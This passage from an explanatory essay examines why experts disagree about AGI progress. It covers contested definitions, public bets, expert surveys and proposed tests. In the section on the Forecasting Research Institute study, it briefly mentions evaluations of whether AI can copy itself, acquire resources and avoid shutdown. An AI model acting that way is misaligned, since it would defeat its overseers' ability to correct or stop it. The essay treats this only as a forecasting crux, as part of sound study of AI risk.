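The same five categories also give different assessments of the Riemann proof. It is spectacular as task performance. It is worth little so far as a replacement for paid work, and Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that it won't help anyone negotiate a contract. On DeepMind's scale, it raises the level of performance in one area but doesn't add breadth. It doesn't improve a profile in which mathematics already has full marks. Whether it shows efficient learning depends on how much training and help Claude needed. People who accept every fact about the proof could therefore rank it anywhere from a historic advance to no advance, depending on which row of the table they use.

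### An argument that may have no end

Most scientific terms start out vague and become precise as people learn more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that "intelligence" may not, because it resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. His examples, in 1956, included art and democracy. People who argue about whether a country is democratic usually understand the word and have enough facts. They disagree because calling a country democratic praises it, and because they give different weights to parts of democracy such as elections, rights and equality. Learning more about the country won't settle which weights to use.

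Intelligence fits much of this description. Calling something intelligent is usually praise, intelligence has many parts, and the rival camps know that others use the word differently. The paper leaves open whether intelligence meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all sides look back to a shared example. Human beings are the obvious candidate, since most definitions of AGI start from people, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that people are general at all.

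If Gallie's account applies, no result will force everyone to agree that AGI has arrived. People could still settle the matter by choosing a definition, as the International Astronomical Union did in 2006 when it voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Some astronomers still object to that definition, but the two sides agree on what Pluto is like.

However, people who disagree about a concept can still agree about progress toward it. Giving women the vote made countries more democratic on almost anyone's understanding of democracy, even among people who would never agree on which country is the most democratic. Similarly, a system that gets better at mathematics, conversation, learning new games and freelance work has improved by nearly every definition in the table. Gallie's idea therefore explains the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived much better than the disagreement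 over whether AI has become any more capable. It also has little to do with the dead-end view, which is a prediction about what current methods can achieve.

### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they say on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar, and a tourist may recite a perfect Hungarian sentence without knowing the language. The same distinction applies to arguments about AI. Everyone can see a system's performance, but general intelligence is a kind of competence, so people have to infer it.

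We make this inference about other people automatically. If someone tells you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, you assume they know roughly how big a frisbee is and that nobody can eat one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has used this example to warn that a program may label the photograph correctly without having any of that knowledge. LeCun thinks fluent language encourages the same mistake. Brown University quotes him as complaining in April 2026 that AI systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they can manipulate language.

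The "stochastic parrot" objection is that LLMs lack the competence their performance suggests. Aaronson used the phrase ironically in the title of his post on the Riemann proof, then had to add a note because many readers thought he was belittling the machines that had produced it.

The distinction is useful, but people can use it to protect a view from any evidence. A sceptic can say that an AI system succeeded without having the competence, and an enthusiast can say that a system has the competence and that a bad prompt or harness caused its failure. Each explanation is sometimes right. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on ARC Prize's games when OpenAI stopped the software from discarding its reasoning, which confirmed that the software had caused part of its earlier failure. Without a check like that, people are likely to choose whichever explanation suits them.

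### Who gains from each answer?

Some of the people who drew the most dramatic conclusions from the Riemann proof had money at stake. Lichtenberg notes that Meta expects to spend $135–145 billion on capital investment in 2026, mostly because of AI, and Wang runs the laboratory that is supposed to justify that spending. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), the AI researcher Kristian Kersting says companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". He suspects that even their warnings serve this purpose, because if a technology is too dangerous for anyone else, its owner becomes indispensable. Wang's warning fits that suspicion in one respect, because he held up Meta's restraint as an example. But he also said that society should not hand itself over to AI, which is an awkward message for the head of a superintelligence laboratory.

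Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has a reason to exist only if LLMs fall short. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) covers his plans for the company and his opinion that the head of Anthropic is "deluded". Marcus's stake is mainly in his reputation. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* says he gained prominence by calling AI "wildly overhyped" and predicting that it would soon flame out. Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning about a danger that would look less urgent if the proof turned out to have little wider significance.

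Informed people can also have personal grievances. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) reports that in January LeCun called Wang "inexperienced". By November the two were disagreeing in public about the Riemann proof.

But people's interests often follow from their beliefs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies using them. LeCun's case supports this. Barfield quotes him as saying in early 2025, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI. That opinion was inconvenient for Meta, and LeCun had not yet founded AMI Labs, so he seems to have started the company because he held the view.

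People's interests are a good reason to discount their testimony, such as an executive's feeling that AGI is close, but not to discount an argument that anyone can check. For example, Marcus points out that medicine has no equivalent of mathlib, and readers can check that whatever he gains by saying it.

### What do surveys of experts show?

Surveying many experts may not remove the influence of personal interests. Barfield contrasts the optimism of company leaders with the 2025 survey in which most AI researchers doubted that scaling up would yield AGI. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about career choices, though, the results depend on where the respondents work. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably answer very differently, and neither they nor the researchers surveyed would be a neutral sample. The 2025 survey was also done before March 2025, so its respondents hadn't seen any of the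 results that people are now arguing about.

The large 2023 survey of AI researchers shows that individual experts are unsure. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that they also gave a 10% chance by 2027. An expert with both estimates doesn't belong firmly to either camp.

Skilled forecasters have also struggled to predict recent events. After the Navier–Stokes solution, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions, whether anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026. Williams reports that they gave it a 10% chance. This miss suggests that general forecasting skill does little to prevent surprises from AI, though it doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, since things with a 10%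 chance should happen one time in ten.

Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked how far AI had already come, which none of these surveys covered. He asked researchers who had spent about twenty years in a subfield of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time. The typical answer was 5–10%, and hardly anyone had noticed progress speeding up. At a constant rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

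Hanson informally polled little more than a dozen people, most of whom he happened to meet, so the results can't represent the field. Requiring twenty years of experience also left out anyone working on newer methods, as well as subfields that had shrunk because machines had solved their main problem. Nobody defined the scale, so two researchers who both said 5% may have had different ideas of what the other 95% contained.

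The extrapolation is even less reliable than the answers. At the rate Hanson's respondents described, between 2012 and 2026 a typical subfield would have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance to human-level ability. That may be roughly right for robot hands, but it is very hard to believe for language. Deep learning began to transform one subfield after another in the same year that Hanson started asking, and people who judged each subfield by its own past had little chance of predicting that.

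Still, 5% is more than zero. Most of these researchers, who were experienced, rather pessimistic, and speaking before LLMs existed, thought their subfield had made some progress toward human-level ability. The question encouraged that answer because it assumed that progress is gradual. Someone who shares David Deutsch's view could only have said zero or refused to answer.

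## What evidence could settle the dispute?

To learn what would change experts' minds about AI progress, it is more useful to ask what should never happen if they are right than to ask how far AI has come, which reveals only what they believe.

| View | What should not happen if it is right | How a holder could explain it away |
|---|---|---|
| No-progress | A system that grew out of today's AI picks a deep problem and creates a good new explanation | The ideas came from its makers or its training text |
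| Dead-end | Today's methods, with more data and computing power, produce a system that can learn whatever people can | The system has changed so much that it no longer uses today's methods |
| Gradual-progress | Abilities stall for many years despite heavy investment, or AGI arrives by a method that owes nothing to existing AI | The stall is temporary, or the new method did owe something |
| Arrival | Existing systems fail at a wide range of mental tasks that nearly anyone can do or learn | People have gaps in their abilities too |

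The replies in the last column are sometimes fair. But if someone can give such a reply whatever happens, their view rules out nothing.

David Deutsch's view is nearly impossible to test, because he thinks an observer can't tell how much of an output the program created. A follower of Popper would answer that nobody can test a philosophical theory by experiment, but people can still criticize it by finding a contradiction or offering a better explanation. That is a reasonable standard for a theory of knowledge, but "AI has made no progress" is also a claim about machines, and Deutsch does accept that one possible result would convince him. Edward Feser's argument that computers only simulate intelligence is compatible with any behaviour. Feser could say that it describes what computers are and isn't meant to predict what they will do, but then it can't help anyone guess whether AI will be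 able to run a company.

The dead-end view is hard to test because "today's methods" isn't clearly defined. The first version of ChatGPT did little except produce text, while its successors reason at length, run programs and are trained on tasks whose results are checked automatically. If one of them learned to drive in twenty hours, Yann LeCun could call it a new kind of system, and his opponents could call it an LLM with additions. They could avoid that argument by agreeing beforehand which designs count as today's methods, but outsiders can't tell whether a system like Astra qualifies while OpenAI keeps its design secret.

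The gradual-progress view rules out very little unless its holders give dates, as some do. Adam Khoja gives an 80% chance that a model will score above 95% on the ten-domain scale by the end of 2030. That forecast will look overconfident if no model has come close by then. The arrival view concerns systems that already exist, so people can test it now. But Chen and colleagues don't say how many failures would be too many, arguing that no exact threshold exists for people either.

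### What have the bets shown?

A bet makes both sides write down what will count before they know the result. When Elon Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029:

- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives,
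- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text,
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen,
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description,
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced a larger stake, after several people joined in, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk never accepted the offer.

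He would probably be the favourite if he had. In a January 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. AI systems have since written very long formal proofs, which makes the last task look much closer. The coding task is harder than it sounds, because very few programmers can reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug.

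Marcus did find an opponent for a later bet. Miles Brundage had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI before leaving in October 2024. That December, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. They kept four from the earlier list and dropped the cooking, so that the result wouldn't depend on robot hardware. They added these:

- write biographies and obituaries good enough for the New York Times, without inventing facts,
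- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours,
- write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases,
- write Pulitzer-calibre books,
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays,
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

The last three allow little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses; if not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. If only the loser had to pay, Brundage would have to think his chance of winning was above 20,000/22,000, or 91%, for those stakes to make sense. But both men promised to donate their amounts regardless, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

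The Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning and Marcus's easier list a 96% chance. These forecasts are consistent because Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. So AI must produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery, even if it does the other seven.

As of December 2026, Marcus is ahead, with just over a year left. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as saying, after Astra's release, that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. That may be too strict, because the judges may count a task that nobody has attempted if a team could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. For the mathematical task, the system has to convert all 20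 papers, and the terms now limit these to papers that rely on already formalized mathematics. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet the terms of the discovery task, because Levent Alpöge guided the work.

Marcus and Brundage agree that completing eight of the ten tasks in their bet would be strong evidence of generality. Completing only seven wouldn't be strong evidence against it, since they describe only four of the tasks as ones to expect of ordinary adults. If Marcus wins, as still seems likely, people who think AI has reached the level of an ordinary person will have little reason to change their minds.

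### Can someone lose a bet and keep their view?

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics exam, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. He thought at least 95% of heavily promoted technologies deliver far less than they promise. *AI Bet!* sets out his $500 bet with Matthew Barnett, who was studying AI trends at Epoch AI. Barnett wins if an AI system gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent exams by 30 January 2029. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

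Barnett took the lead within three months. Caplan scored GPT-4 at 73 on the same exam, where an A started at 60, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Barnett had graded a separate attempt at 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan first suspected that his blog post had leaked into the training data, so he tried GPT-4 on an exam for a course he had never taught. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model beat every student.

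He refused to concede in March 2023 and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The deadline is two years away, but models have improved so much since GPT-4 that Barnett is now almost certain to win.

Caplan changed his mind about the software. He had expected it to earn a C that year and a B in three years, and he admitted that his rule about new technologies had failed. But in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he says he doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon and expects its full effects to take decades to appear, as electricity's did. Karnofsky, who thinks AI may transform the world economy for better or worse, wins $5,000 if something that drastic happens by the end of 2044. Someone can consistently believe that AI gets top marks in economics and that the economy won't change much for years.

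Barnett had reacted differently when he lost a bet of his own. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, challenged people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett said in November 2022 that he would probably lose, explained how his views had changed, and conceded the following March. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Caplan's exams tested one kind of ability, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen terms to stand for the larger claim, so losing gave them a reason to reconsider it.

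The writer Freddie deBoer tried to avoid arguments about intelligence by offering Scott Alexander a bet that the economy would stay basically normal through February 2029. His reason, which Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, was that people can measure unemployment and wages, whereas nobody has defined AGI scientifically. The LessWrong user zeshen lists some of the bet's conditions, including that the richest 1% must receive less than 35% of income. The terms are clear, but deBoer could still win if AGI arrived in 2028 but businesses were slow to use it.

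Even a carefully worded forecast can leave room for argument. In mid-2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisited ten forecasts from January, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The result was more ambiguous on closer inspection, though the forecast had at first seemed clearly wrong.

### Could a machine from 1911 discover relativity?

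Demis Hassabis has proposed a test in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Much of what the theory drew on was known by 1911. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces, and Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.

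Researchers have built small models of this sort. A group that includes economists at the University of Zurich made Ranke-4B, a family of LLMs trained on old text, including one whose training data stops at 1913. They designed it for studying history rather than discovering physics. In 2026 Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of famous later experiments. It produced sentences suggesting that light comes in definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, though Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly. The sentences are striking, but choosing which experiments to describe is a large part of the discovery, and Hla already knew the answers when he chose them.

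If a model trained only on text up to 1911 failed to discover relativity, the failure would be hard to interpret because so little old text is available. Ranke-4B learned from about 80 billion tokens, while the leading LLMs train on trillions. LeCun could blame the method, while an enthusiast could say the model had too little data. Failure would also be weak evidence about human-level intelligence, since almost no one else came close to the theory despite having the same information as Einstein.

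Success would be much more informative, provided that the training data contained nothing written later. Even one old textbook with a modern introduction might reveal the answer. If developers could rule that out, it would be very hard to maintain that LLMs only recombine what they have read, unless what Einstein did also counts as recombining.

A series of tests of increasing difficulty would be more useful than a single test that nearly everyone fails. Developers could train models on text up to 1880, 1890, 1900 and so on, then ask each to make discoveries that people made in the following ten years, including minor ones. If bigger models made harder discoveries, that would be evidence of progress long before any of them found relativity.

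### Quantum gravity and its story

The one result that Deutsch says would convince him is a future GPT-8 solving quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum theory, and being able to tell the story of how and why it did so. Sam Altman asked him about this scenario at an event in Berlin in September 2025.

In a later comment reported by The Decoder, he said the story matters because we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that you can't test for AGI as you would test software. A machine told to "solve quantum gravity" would therefore lack the part of the story he cares about most.

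LLMs are trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs, so an LLM could easily make up a plausible account of how it reached a discovery. But its developer would have a record of its prompts, drafts and failed attempts, and could check the account against that record. Historians have much less evidence of how Einstein made his discoveries, because he left letters and notebooks but no complete record of his thoughts.

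A theory of quantum gravity may be harder to check than GPT-8's story of how it found one. The effects of quantum gravity should become obvious only at energies about 10^15 times those of the largest particle accelerator, so physicists might argue for decades about whether GPT-8 had solved the problem or only produced an elegant theory. Altman's test would be more practical with a problem that experiments could settle within a few years, though the system would still have to choose the problem itself.

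### Learning a new job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, proposes testing whether a machine can learn a job, since nearly all intelligent people have done that but most could never find a theory of gravity. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate who uses an ordinary computer, with a browser and video calls. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

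However, a machine could pass by relying on prior knowledge of call centres. To measure learning, the judge would need to test it in an unfamiliar job, perhaps at a company with its own products and unwritten rules, and compare results over time. Suppose an AI system handles 60% of cases well on its first day and 62% after three months, while a new employee goes from 30% to 85%. The system starts ahead but learns almost nothing from the job. The judge could also start a fresh copy of the system in the third month. If it did as well as the experienced copy, the experience would have made no difference.

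This would test the ability for which GPT-5 scored zero on the ten-domain scale. It would also help distinguish a lack of ability from slow adoption. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that real AGI would spread through businesses very quickly, because it could read a company's files in minutes and share what it learned with every copy. He points out that skilled immigrants join an unfamiliar economy immediately. Laws and distrust can still slow adoption, but an employer who gives a system three months to learn a job has removed most of those obstacles.

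An LLM that learned a job at a human rate would refute the claim that LLMs can't do continual learning. It wouldn't refute LeCun's view unless the job involved the physical world. A better test of his view, based on his own example, is whether an AI can learn to drive the way a teenager does, in a place its developers haven't mapped.

### Work that a machine can't check

Gary Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect AI to do well where a machine can test the answers, so success at such work can't decide between them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains why there is so little evidence about other kinds of work. Researchers want benchmarks they can run quickly and automatically, which limits their choice to tidy tasks with clear endings.

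Some researchers have started looking for evidence in messier work. In a July podcast episode, Wiblin (2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organize live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. He calls the difference between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

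A café eventually makes money or doesn't, but that result takes too long and costs too much to get for a developer to use it to train a model millions of times. This suggests a way to test Marcus's claim about research. AI systems and experienced scientists could each propose twenty research projects, and a laboratory could carry out all forty without telling its staff who proposed which. Two years later, independent experts could rate the results. If the AI's projects turned out as well as the scientists', Marcus's boundary between checkable and open-ended problems would look much less important. If they turned out far worse while AI kept proving theorems, that would support his claim in a way the Riemann proof couldn't.

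### What happens when opponents work together?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks trying to find out why people disagree about the danger from AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute published the results in March 2024.

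At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried participants had become less worried. Among the questions that events would answer by 2030, the most useful for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

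Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because weeks of discussion did so little. The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics' median chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 90%, and the other group's was 88%. They disagreed about how soon it would cause harm and how well society would respond. Over the next thousand years, their estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the others. The project was about danger rather than progress, but it shows that people can agree on what AI will be able to do and still disagree widely about what it means.

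Another group of opponents made more progress by looking for agreement. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming far more capable than people within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the same month, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. In a joint statement that November, authors from both sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, and that AI might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that "strong AGI" might not arrive this decade, but would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

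The prediction about benchmarks is valuable because both sides gave it a high probability. When scores on one benchmark after another reached the top in 2026, neither side could claim that the other had been refuted. As with Ann and Ben, only a result that one side expected much more than the other could help settle the dispute.

### Which parts need a definition?

Evidence can settle most disputes about ability. Whether an LLM can learn a new job in three months, or manage a café without losing money, is a factual question, even if the tests are expensive. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reports Valerio Capraro's complaint that the people who announce AGI have replaced an older idea of general intelligence, based on robustness, generalization and reliability, with success on benchmarks. Researchers can test these sceptics' standards too, because all three qualities can be measured at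 least roughly.

The route to AGI is harder to judge in advance. If the first undisputed AGI is an enlarged LLM, the view that LLMs are a dead end will be wrong. If it has a completely different design, historians will be able to trace which ideas it used and how much of the research LLMs did. Until then, Sarma and colleagues suggest two results that should make anyone who expects a long wait reconsider: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened yet. METR's longest time horizons are now about a week, and Anthropic put the share of research led by Claude at 26% in August.

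Even a complete history of the first AGI might not settle whether LLMs led to it. If an LLM wrote the code for an AGI that shared none of its design, some people would say that LLMs had led to AGI, and others would say they had only been an incidental tool. To settle that, they would have to agree on how much LLMs must have helped to deserve credit.

Whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. He meant that an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. Someone who thinks AGI should be able to build such a company could accept both of Huang's judgments about what the agents can do and still deny that AGI has arrived, so no experiment on the agents would resolve the disagreement.
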